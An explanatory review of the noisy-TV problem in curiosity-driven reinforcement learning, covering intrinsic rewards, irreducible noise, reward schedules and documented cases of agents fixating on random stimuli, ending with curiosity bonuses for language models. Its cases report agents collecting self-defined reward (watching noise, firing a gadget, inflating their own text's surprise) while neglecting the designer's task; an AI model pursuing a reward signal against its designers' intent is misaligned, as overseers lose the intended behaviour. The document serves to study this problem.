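# Why novelty-seeking learners get captured by unpredictable stimuli, and what research on compulsion suggests

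## Intrinsic rewards, reward schedules and what counts as capture

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some agents also reward themselves for encountering things they cannot predict or have rarely seen, because this encourages them to explore. But a random signal stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it, so an agent rewarded for unpredictability may keep returning to the signal and learn nothing. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent with a remote control flips through random channels and neglects its task. This looks similar to a behavior psychologists have long studied, in which animals and people keep working for rewards that arrive unpredictably. Whether the two are alike in more than appearance depends partly on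 how the terms are defined.

### Why designers added a second reward

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent chooses according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In a maze, the state might be the agent's position and the actions might be moves in four directions, with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, that shows part of the state.

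Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the reward for reaching an exit ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its full value.

This works well when reward comes often. When reward is sparse, the agent usually receives zero and can't tell a good move from a bad one. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to looking for a favourite cheese in a huge supermarket with no sign of whether you are getting closer. The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then, but *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such methods explore too inefficiently when feedback is sparse.

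In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) had twelve people search for a goal in an environment with ten other states and four actions in each. In each state on the path to the goal, one action led forward and two led to traps from which the participant had to start the path again. Someone choosing purely at random would take about 10,000 actions to reach the goal for the first time. The participants took 118 on average, with no feedback along the way, so they were not choosing purely at random.

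Designers supply artificial agents with guidance of this kind through intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, for example from the error in its own predictions. Task reward is what the environment supplies for doing what the designer or experimenter wants; most papers call it extrinsic reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the usual combination as

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

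where β is a weight that the designer picks. Some experiments drop the task reward and train on the intrinsic part alone.

A made-up case shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on β. Suppose that γ = 0.99, that reaching the maze's exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and that one corner gives an intrinsic reward of 0.1 at every step, for ever. With β = 0.5, staying in the corner is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, which is more than an exit at any distance. With β = 0.05, the corner is worth 0.5 and an exit twenty steps away is worth 0.82, so the agent leaves. The corner can hold the agent in this example because its intrinsic reward never shrinks. Whether intrinsic reward shrinks with experience depends on what the agent measures, and if it did shrink here, the agent would eventually leave the corner at either setting.

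### Surprise, novelty, information gain and learning progress

Surprise is how unexpected an observation is, given the previous state and action. In an example from Xu and colleagues, you come home to find the fridge gone because your flatmate has sent it for repair. A common formula for surprise is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened. In base 2, an event with probability one half carries one bit of surprise, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about ten. Many agents instead use prediction error, the distance between the predicted observation and the real one.

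Novelty is how rarely a state has come up, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. If the flatmate had warned you, the kitchen without its fridge would still have been novel, but no longer surprising. In their environment of eleven states (ten plus the goal), Xu and colleagues calculated a state's novelty as −log[(visits to the state + 1) / (total steps + 11)]. Using natural logarithms, a state visited five times in five steps has a novelty of about 1.0, and one visited five times in 500 steps has a novelty of about 4.4.

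An event can also be surprising without being novel. On a shuffled playlist of old favourites, every song is familiar, but the next one is always hard to guess. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, trace the difference to the processes involved, since detecting novelty means checking memory, while surprise requires comparing the event with an expectation.

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the environment works. Suppose an unlabelled switch in a new flat might control either of two lamps. The first press shows which lamp it controls and yields one bit of information, and later presses yield none. Formally, information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before it, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Can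 In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) treats information gain as the ideal signal for exploration, but one that is hard to compute because exact belief updates are infeasible in most rich environments.

Learning progress, which is how much the agent's predictions have improved over recent experience, takes less computation to approximate. Someone who listens to a foreign radio station every day guesses the next word a little better each week, and that improvement is the learning progress, however poor the guesses still are. It drops to zero once the listener has mastered the language, and it is also zero, on average, for someone listening to static. Elmoznino and colleagues measure how much better the model predicts an observation after learning from it than before. Hou and colleagues subtract the current model's error from the error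 they would expect of the model before its latest update.

The names are not stable across the literature. What Barto and colleagues describe under the name "Bayesian surprise", for instance, is information gain.

### Uncertainty that data can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

Uncertainty is epistemic, or reducible, if more data would remove it, and aleatoric, or irreducible, if no amount of data would. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds on both, but a dictionary settles the second question (it means head), while nothing settles the first before the coin lands.

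Most real situations combine learnable uncertainty with irreducible noise. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin that may be biased. Flipping it many times will reveal the bias, but each flip stays as random as before. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the entropy of the noise, which is the average surprise that would remain if the predictor knew precisely how the environment worked.

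If a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, the first flip has a 0.75 probability of heads and an expected surprise of 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits are information about which kind of coin it is, and 0.5 bits are noise. After a long run of mixed results, the coin is certainly fair, and each further flip carries one bit of surprise but no information about the coin.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the learner can get. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a learner that draws all its samples from one place, where the labels are coin flips, although a hidden bit fixes the label at a second place. A million more samples from the first place would provide no information about the second, but one sample from the second would reveal the label there. An exploring agent chooses where its data come from, so its uncertainty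 should count as reducible if any action open to it would bring the missing information. By this test, an agent that never leaves a corner of the maze where observations are random still has plenty of reducible uncertainty about the rest of the maze.

A noisy TV is any source of observations that stay unpredictable however long the agent watches. Hou and colleagues distinguish state noise, like a TV left on, from action-triggered noise, which appears only when the agent does something, such as pressing a button on the remote.

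An agent can prefer noise without mistaking it for something learnable. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the machine's display off. The other withholds the answer and keeps the display running with random digits and colours. The display's exact probabilities are already in the agent's model, so the agent learns nothing by watching. Yet when the reward is surprise, every optimal policy chooses the display, at every discount factor between 0 and 1. This theorem is about optimal policies and does not describe how any particular agent behaves in training, but it shows that the problem is in the reward, so better knowledge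 of the noise cannot correct it.

### Reward schedules

In the cases so far the observations are random, whereas psychologists have mostly worked with random rewards, delivered on a schedule. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on how many responses the animal or person makes. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next response earns it.

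| Schedule | What earns the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A set number of responses | A factory pays a worker for every ten items |
| Variable ratio | A number of responses that varies around a set mean | A laboratory lever pays after 10 presses, then 30, then 20 |
| Random ratio | Any response, each with the same chance | A slot machine |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | A hospital pump allows a patient one dose of painkiller an hour |
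| Variable or random interval | The first response after an unpredictable time | Someone checks a phone for new messages |

Responding twice as fast doubles the average reward rate on a ratio schedule but barely changes it on an interval schedule, where elapsed time limits how often rewards become available.

Textbooks often treat variable-ratio and random-ratio schedules as the same thing. The University of Central Florida's *Reinforcement Schedules*, for example, classes gambling as variable ratio. The two schedules differ in how long a losing streak can last. On a variable ratio, the largest number on the experimenter's list sets the limit. Doyle, Freeman and Huskinson (2025) explain in *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders* that on a random ratio of 20, each response has a 5% chance of reward whatever came before. About one in twenty-two runs of sixty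 responses therefore brings no reward. Experimenters sometimes limit these streaks. In *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018) worried that their rats would give up, so they guaranteed a reward on the next press after sixty unrewarded ones.

On these schedules, the counterpart of surprise is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Many learning models use it to update expectations. On a random ratio of 20 with a reward of 1, a learner with perfect knowledge of the odds expects 0.05 per response, so each win produces an error of +0.95 and each loss an error of −0.05. The errors average zero but never shrink, much as the flips of a fair coin never stop being surprising. The parallel is limited because a food pellet has value to a hungry rat whether or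 not its timing is random, while the static on a noisy TV has value to the agent only because a designer defined the reward to include it.

### Measuring capture and compulsion

A learner is captured when it keeps returning to a source after the source has stopped yielding learning or task reward, at the expense of better options. Compulsion is behaviour that continues even though it harms the one performing it or has lost its value to them. Both are matters of degree, and the evidence for them is how much time the learner spends at the source, whether it persists after the learning or reward ends, and whether it persists despite harm or better options.

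The easiest measure of capture to record is time spent with a stimulus. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) put people in an environment with a large random region and measured the share of steps they spent there. A high share by itself is little proof of capture, because a learner has to sample a source to find out that it is random. A fair comparison is an agent that seeks information gain in the same environment, since its visits become less frequent once there is nothing left to learn.

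Persistence, measured by how long visits continue after the reward ends, therefore matters more than total visits. The reward can end because predictions have stopped improving or because an experimenter has switched it off. Modirshanechi and colleagues tracked whether participants' searches grew shorter from one episode to the next when a route to a rewarded goal was already available.

By definition, a captured agent forgoes a better option, such as the exit it never reaches. It may also suffer a penalty, such as lost money, lost sleep or an electric shock. Calling the behaviour compulsive requires evidence that it continues despite such a penalty. Drug research uses similar markers. Doyle and colleagues list drug seeking while no drug is available, and drug taking despite negative consequences, among the outcomes that unpredictable access might worsen.

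Capture does not by itself imply compulsion. An agent that maximises total reward may lose none of it by sitting in front of a noisy TV, even though its designer wanted it to find the exit. One way to probe further is to subtract a penalty from that total for each visit. If the agent leaves as soon as the penalty exceeds the reward from the visits, it was making a trade-off, and a badly set β explains the whole episode. If it stays and its total reward falls, even after ample experience of the penalty, its behaviour begins to look like compulsion. Compulsion can also arise without noise, as it can with cigarettes, which deliver nicotine quite reliably.

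The test depends on whether we judge the agent's good by task reward or by total reward. If we use task reward, every captured agent harms itself, and the comparison with addiction is true by definition. If we use total reward, the comparison needs evidence. Why does capture happen, even in agents that model the noise correctly? Which reward designs resist it, and what do they give up? Does a captured learner resemble a person with an addiction in anything beyond the hours involved?

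## Why a prediction-error reward does not fade on random signals

An agent that rewards itself for prediction error has two parts that learn at the same time. A world model predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and a controller picks the actions. Training lowers the model's error, but that error is also the controller's reward, so the controller's own training pushes it up. As Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, puts it, the model's loss is the controller's gain. One round of the loop goes like this:

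1. The model predicts what the agent will observe after its next action.
2. The agent acts, and the environment returns the real observation.
3. The agent measures the distance between the two and takes it as its intrinsic reward.
4. A training step changes the model so that it would have predicted this observation more closely.
5. Another training step changes the controller so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

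Step 4 should make the reward temporary. The agent goes where its model is poor, the model improves, the reward there falls, and the agent moves on. This can work well when most of what the agent sees is learnable. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone, without rewarding them for the game score. One version still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games they tried. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each missing brick leaves a pattern that is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the model already predicts well, so the agent learned to hit bricks and stay alive.

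On a random signal, step 4 soon has nothing left to improve, while steps 3 and 5 carry on as before.

### The part of the error that training cannot remove

Let x be the next observation, μ its average over all the times the agent might take this action in this state, and p the model's prediction. Then

expected squared error = (μ − p)² + variance of x

Let x be the signal, μ its mean and p the learner's prediction. The squared error (x − p)² is the sum of (x − μ)², (μ − p)² and a cross term, which averages zero because x lies above and below μ by equal amounts on average. Training moves p towards μ, which shrinks (μ − p)² towards zero. The term (x − μ)² does not contain p, so no prediction can reduce it.

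*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) splits the removable part of the error further, into bias and variance. If the same model were trained many times on different samples of experience, the bias term would come from any gap between its average prediction and μ, and the variance term from the scatter of individual predictions around that average. This variance is different from the variance of x. More data shrink the scatter, so an exploring agent should seek out the variance term. But the agent observes only the total error, which can be large because of noise or bias even when the scatter is tiny.

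Squared error might seem to be at fault here, since a model that outputs a single number has no way to express that it expects randomness. A model that outputs probabilities can express this, and the agent can then take surprise, −log q, as its reward. If P is the true distribution of outcomes and q the model's, the average reward is

expected reward = entropy of P + KL(P‖q)

where the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth from the model's prediction. Training drives that term to zero and leaves the entropy. Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model therefore earns the entropy of the transition, and that the agent will seek the transitions where it is highest.

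Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model starts by giving heads a probability of 50%. The reward is one bit per flip at first. Once the model has learned the bias, the average reward falls to 0.47 bits per flip and stays there. A fair coin always gives one bit per flip and a fair eight-sided die always gives three bits per roll, so an agent with perfect models of all three would choose to roll the die.

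### A pixel and a corridor

A pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability at every look has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. A model that predicts 0.9 has an expected squared error of (0.9 − 0.5)² + 0.25 = 0.41. Training brings the prediction to 0.5, after which the squared error, and so the reward, is exactly 0.25 at every look, whichever value appears.

In a corridor that the model can learn, each visit reduces the prediction error by a tenth, so the rewards for successive visits are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on.

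| Visit or look | Corridor pays | Corridor total | Pixel pays | Pixel total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 5.22 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 14 | 0.254 | 7.71 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| 15 | 0.229 | 7.94 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 9.85 | 0.25 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 25.00 |

After 14 visits, another visit to the corridor gives less reward than a look at the pixel. The corridor's total reward can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the pixel gives that much in 40 looks. If the agent can switch freely between the two, its best plan is to visit the corridor 14 times and then watch the pixel for good, which leaves 23% of the corridor's original prediction error in place. An agent that looks further ahead still prefers the pixel. With a discount factor of 0.99, it earns a discounted total of 25 from a lifetime of watching the pixel and about 9.2 from a lifetime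 in the corridor.

Adding more corridors only postpones the switch to the pixel. Fifty corridors would occupy the agent for 700 visits if it found them all, but an agent already at the pixel may not look for them. Rescaling the reward doesn't help either. Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much its discounted sum varies, which keeps the reward's size steady during training. But this divides the rewards from the pixel and the corridor by the same number, so the pixel's reward remains larger.

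Around the fourteenth visit, the corridor and the pixel both give a reward of 0.25. The only difference is that the corridor's rewards have been falling and the pixel's have not.

The problem is worse on real screens because they have many pixels. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a grid world in which half the cells show 200 new random binary pixels at every visit. A model can do no better than predict 0.5 for each of these pixels, so its squared errors add up to 200 × 0.25 = 50. The reward is the distance, which is the square root of this sum, so it can't settle below about 7.07. Each cell in the other half shows a fixed pattern of 200 pixels. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of 7.07 there too, so the learnable cells don't start with a higher reward than the noisy ones, as the corridor did. Their reward falls below that of the noisy cells as soon as the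 model begins to learn them, and an agent rewarded for raw error ended up spending all its time in the noisy half.

### Sources that are only random to the learner

The reward persists whenever the model's error stops falling before it reaches zero, whether or not the signal is truly random. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction error may be high: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the necessary information or is too simple, or training fails to find the best version of the model. Prediction error is a good guide to exploration only when it is high for the first reason.

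A predictable signal can act like a noisy TV if the learner's model is too simple to represent the rule behind it. Suppose a lamp glows when exactly one of two switches is up, and all four settings of the switches are equally common. A model that can only add up a separate contribution from each switch does best by predicting 0.5 every time. Its squared error stays at 0.25, the same as for the random pixel, even though the switches fully determine whether the lamp glows.

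Partial observation also keeps prediction error from fading. A single video frame of a ball in flight doesn't show which way the ball is moving. If half the balls go left and half go right, the prediction that minimizes squared error is midway between the two, and it is wrong every time. The error drops once the model also receives the previous frame.

A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed formula to turn a starting number into a long stream of digits that looks random. Someone who knew the formula and the starting number could predict every digit, but a network that can't work them out from the screen does no better than 0.5 per pixel. The "random" screens in simulated mazes usually come from generators like this, so the standard noisy TV is generally deterministic.

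These cases give the designer different options. A larger model would learn to predict the lamp and a second frame would reveal the ball's direction, but neither would help with a good pseudorandom generator. Bhaskara and Wang instead define the noise floor relative to the learner, measuring it by the best model that a given network and training method actually reach. This makes sense if the aim is to use a small model's capacity where it can learn something. The drawback is that the agent would also stop seeking out the lamp, which a better model could have learned to predict.

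If the corridor's error shrank by a thousandth per visit rather than a tenth, the corridor would keep giving more reward than the pixel for 1,386 visits. This would not count as capture, because the agent would still be learning, but for most of that time an observer would struggle to distinguish such slow learning from capture.

### Noise the agent passes and noise it triggers

Passive noise, like a TV left on, does the least harm when it is everywhere. If rain on the camera adds 0.25 to the intrinsic reward at every step, every course of action gains the same amount, so the agent's ranking of them doesn't change.

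There is an exception when an action can end the run. In the earlier maze, reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, endless rain is worth 0.05 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 1.25, so the agent does better by never leaving. Burda and colleagues met a related problem in Atari games. In some of them, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough for an agent to score highly. They therefore removed the signal that a game had ended, so that dying became just another transition.

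A passive TV in one corner of the maze gives reward only while it is in view. An agent walking past collects a little extra reward but has to stop or come back to collect more. An agent elsewhere in the maze gives up nothing by exploring.

When an agent can trigger noise itself, as with a TV remote control, it can do so in every room. It loses 0.25 in reward for each step it spends walking instead of pressing the button. Walking twenty steps to an unexplored corridor therefore loses it 5, half of all the reward the corridor could ever provide. Pressing the button is also easier to learn than returning to a distant screen, which takes a whole sequence of moves. The reward follows the press at once, so step 5 of the loop strengthens that one action directly. Burda and colleagues describe the result as an agent that can reward itself without making any progress.

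A common defence against noise also fails when the agent's actions trigger the noise. Some designs keep only the features of an observation that depend on the agent's actions, which in principle removes a TV left on. But if the agent has a remote, the picture depends on its actions and is kept. Mavor-Parker and colleagues built their agent specifically for this kind of noise.

The two kinds differ in degree, since walking up to a screen is also an action. Bhaskara and Wang's grid world has no button, and the noise depends only on which cell the agent stands on, but it still captured the agent completely. Capture depends on how much the agent's choices change the amount of noise it receives, and on how little effort those choices take.

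### Two papers from 1991

The objection to the error reward is almost as old as the reward itself. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding a controller for mismatches between what its model expected and what happened. An extra output learned to predict the size of the model's error, and the controller learned to choose actions that raised this output. Boredom was meant to follow automatically, because a situation would stop producing reward once the model had learned it. For a random pixel, however, an accurate forecast of the squared error settles at 0.25 instead of falling to zero.

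Schmidhuber identified the problem in a second paper from the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). He observed that in a non-deterministic environment the controller would concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts and keep receiving reward, although the model could not be expected to improve. He proposed rewarding the improvement in the model's predictions instead. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), he wrote that the first design had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor with a high error would get better. He added that this assumption can also fail in deterministic worlds, when the predictor or its learning algorithm is limited.

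Bhaskara and Wang express the same assumption as a formula, in which the useful reward is the model's present error minus the error that would remain after training. The first 1991 design is the special case where that remaining error is zero everywhere. This is reasonable if the world is deterministic and the model is capable, but it is wrong when the learner faces a noisy TV.

Prediction error nevertheless remained in use, partly because the model has to make a prediction at every step anyway, and comparing it with the outcome takes almost no extra computation. Twenty-seven years after the two papers, Burda and colleagues acknowledged that measures of improvement avoid the attraction to noise, but found that they require a lot of computation and are hard to scale up.

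## Documented cases of agents fixating on noise

Most evidence that noise captures agents comes from experiments in which researchers added the noise deliberately. These experiments can show that capture happens, but not how often it would happen in an environment built for other purposes. A few cases arose by accident.

### Televisions that researchers planted

The best-known case comes from Burda and colleagues' large-scale study, published in August 2018. They built a simulated 3D maze with nine rooms and started the agent in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received prediction error as an intrinsic reward typically learned to reach it every time.

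The researchers then placed a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the TV to a random channel. They tried two intrinsic rewards, both based on predicting a compressed description of the next image instead of its pixels. In one, the description comes from a network trained to infer which action the agent took, so it retains the TV picture, which the agent can change. In the other, the description comes from a network with fixed random weights.

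The TV drastically slowed learning, but in long enough runs, agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. This is probably because agents act partly at random during training, so some eventually stumbled on the goal, and the task reward then reinforced the route they had taken. Burda and colleagues designed the maze to illustrate the problem, which they had not seen in their experiments on ordinary games.

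Later accounts made the result sound more absolute. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* that the agent "learns to switch channels forever". In a blog post about the same work, Savinov and Lillicrap wrote that an agent seeking surprise would eventually stay in front of the TV forever, and they included a clip of an agent stuck there. Permanent capture is a reasonable prediction for a thought experiment, but some agents in the maze got away. A clip of an agent at the TV is also what one would expect during slow learning.

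The maze experiment also doesn't show how much of the slowdown was due to capture. The published results measure how often agents earned the goal reward, not how long they spent at the TV. Even if an agent doesn't seek out the TV, an extra action makes random search less efficient, and a changing picture makes the images harder to learn from. Agents without intrinsic reward could have shown how large these effects were, but they never found the goal even without a TV.

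Savinov and colleagues did make such a comparison in DMLab, a simulator that generates a new 3D maze for each episode. They filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random pictures. The picture changed at every step in one version, and only when the agent used a special action in four others. The table gives the average task reward over 30 runs, with 10 points each time the agent reached the goal.

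| Task and agent | No TV | Changes at every step | Changes on the agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, task reward only | 27.0 | 11.6 | 8.5 to 11.5 |
| Easier maze, with prediction error | 23.8 | 7.7 | 6.9 to 10.5 |
| Harder maze, task reward only | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 to 8.3 |
| Harder maze, with prediction error | 11.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 to 5.7 |

In the easier maze, both agents lost between about 55% and 70% of their score with the TV present, so the intrinsic reward explains little of the loss. It seems to matter more in the harder maze, where the agent without it lost at most 29% and the agent with it lost 46% to 66%. But most of the larger loss appeared even when the picture changed at every step. In that condition, the agent saw the same noise whatever it did and had nothing to seek out. The noise probably masked the useful part of the intrinsic reward. Only the further drop, from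 6.0 to between 3.8 and 5.7, could be a sign of capture, and some of that may come from having an extra action.

The time an agent spends near a noise source is more direct evidence of fixation. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares a goal-seeking agent called SGCRL with an agent that uses random network distillation (RND), which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. Both were tested in a grid of rooms, one of which contained a noisy TV. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the TV room as SGCRL did. Yet the TV lowered the RND agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL. An agent can evidently spend much more time near noise without a large drop in success.

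*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a program that runs idealised Bayesian agents in small mazes in a web browser. Its "Hooked on noise" demonstration is the clearest and simplest case in which a researcher planted the noise deliberately. Aslanides put a noise source next to the agent's starting square in a 10 × 10 grid. The source produced random observations from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. Two of the agents sought entropy, meaning their reward rose as the probability of an observation fell. Both stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third, which sought information gain, explored normally.

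The information-seeking agent ignored the same noise, so this is strong evidence about the reward's role. It is weak evidence about how often capture occurs, because Aslanides describes the maze as adversarial and each run lasted only about 200 steps.

### Noise that nobody planted

Aslanides found a milder version of the same behaviour in a maze without the noise source. This maze contained a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. When the agents' model allowed for only one dispenser, finding it resolved all their other uncertainty about the maze. Only its rewards remained unpredictable, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser. After 200 steps they had explored about 66% of the maze, compared with 77% for the information-seeking agent. Part of that gap arose because the information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, which took it across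 new squares.

The unpredictable dispenser was also the best place to be because it kept giving task reward, so staying there doesn't count as capture. The entropy-seeking agents even collected more of this reward than an agent designed to maximise it, a result that Aslanides could not explain.

Savinov and colleagues observed an unplanned fixation in their 3D DMLab mazes before they added any TV. DMLab's standard set of actions includes firing a gadget, which doesn't help an agent find a goal. An agent rewarded for prediction error fired it until the ammunition ran out.

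Without the task reward, the agent fired even more. Its score for area covered rose early in training, then fell, ending at 72. Agents with no reward of any kind scored 191. This is what one would expect if the reward for new places faded while the reward for firing did not.

Savinov and Lillicrap explain in the blog post that an agent could in theory predict the mark the gadget leaves on a wall, so firing is not random noise, but the prediction takes more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. Removing the gadget did not solve the problem, as the prediction-error agent then scored 87 for coverage, against 217 for the agent without rewards. Based on the videos, the researchers suspected that it stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most, but they did not test this hypothesis.

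The evidence that the gadget attracted the agent is fairly good, since the coverage scores come from 30 runs and the videos clearly show the agent firing. There is only weak evidence that the gadget made the agent reach fewer goals. Among the tasks that had a goal, the prediction-error agent scored slightly higher than the agent without intrinsic reward in the two harder ones (11.2 against 8.6, and 2.7 against 1.5) and slightly lower in the easiest.

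The strongest case in which the noise was not added to distract the agent comes from Atari games, where the August 2018 study had found no sign of the problem. Two months later, Burda and colleagues trained a prediction-error agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many connected rooms in which points are rare. By the end of training, the agent was going back and forth between two rooms. The cause was sticky actions, a feature that makes the game randomly repeat the player's previous action. Researchers use it to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. With sticky actions, an agent at the edge of a room cannot predict whether its next step will leave it where it is or bring up a completely different picture.

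The agent finished with an average score of 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without intrinsic reward and 8,152 for one using random network distillation. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!. The case is strong because the researchers identified both the behaviour and the source of the randomness, and the agent also scored poorly. However, they did not rerun the game without sticky actions, which would have shown how much those actions lowered the score.

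Sticky actions did not always do this much damage. In Venture, which also had them, the prediction-error agent scored 1,712, while the agent without intrinsic reward scored zero. A little randomness in the controls probably does harm only in games where it can cause a large change on the screen at a particular spot, such as a doorway.

Agents can also fixate when there is no noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent using random network distillation often collected all the points it reliably could, then kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience. Someone who saw only the repetition could easily mistake it for capture by noise.

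Nobody seems to have published a case of noise capturing a physical robot. Recent work on curious robots often uses simulation. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), for instance, describes robot arms that choose movements whose results they predict badly, and one version uses the raw prediction error of its world model as a reward. The arms move in front of a fixed simulated camera, which probably records little randomness for them to fixate on. A camera in a workshop would record much more, such as people walking past and light flickering on metal. In September 2025, Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration near noisy TVs as an open problem.

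### Are language-model agents curious at all?

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Models tend to settle too early on a narrow range of answers, so some researchers add a bonus for variety, which they call curiosity.

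*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that varied output from a language model shouldn't be called curiosity. Schmidhuber, a co-author, proposed the prediction-error reward in 1991. According to the paper, a language model in use is a fixed function that takes in the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Several common techniques are meant to make an agent explore, such as drawing many answers, searching through a tree of partial answers or retrieving documents. These change the input text or the way tokens are drawn from the probabilities, but the function stays the same, so the agent's behaviour varies without the agent learning anything about its surroundings.

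On their account, a curious agent has to do four things:

- predict how its environment will respond to its actions;
- improve those predictions from what it observes;
- choose actions because it expects them to improve the predictions;
- keep the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in.

An agent doing open-ended research must also decide for itself what to investigate. For example, two agents studying a new material might choose their experiments differently. One generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment that would best distinguish between the hypotheses.

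One objection is that language models learn from their context, since their predictions improve as observations accumulate in it. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two conditions, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears with the context. The second point is less convincing, because a person who forgot each day's discoveries overnight could still be curious during the day. The first point is the relevant one for capture, because unpredictable things can only capture an agent if unpredictability affects what it does.

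Experiments suggest that unexpected information often has little effect on language-model agents. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers left a file containing the solution in the environment where an agent was working on computer tasks. The agent used the file in only 37% of first attempts. Prompting it to reflect when it found the file raised this to 53%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, made almost no difference. This is nearly the opposite of capture, since the agent often ignored something unexpected and useful.

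### Bonuses for a model's own text

The same agents may be more exposed during training, if the training includes a curiosity bonus. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that many such bonuses measure the model's own text and not the environment's response to it. Their main example is the method of Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*. Its first bonus is the average surprise of the model at its own answer:

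bonus = −(1/T) × the sum of log π(token) over the T tokens of the answer

where π(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token before choosing it. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum, using natural logarithms. A digit picked at random from ten equally likely ones adds 2.3, and a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 adds 11.5.

A model that gets a bonus for surprising text acts as its own noisy TV. It can raise its reward at any moment by choosing less likely words, but it learns nothing from doing so because the probabilities are its own. For answers of a given length, the average bonus is the entropy of the model's output per token. The problem is in one way worse than a TV in a maze, because watching a TV doesn't make an agent more random, whereas the bonus trains the model to spread its probabilities more evenly, which makes its later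 text even more surprising.

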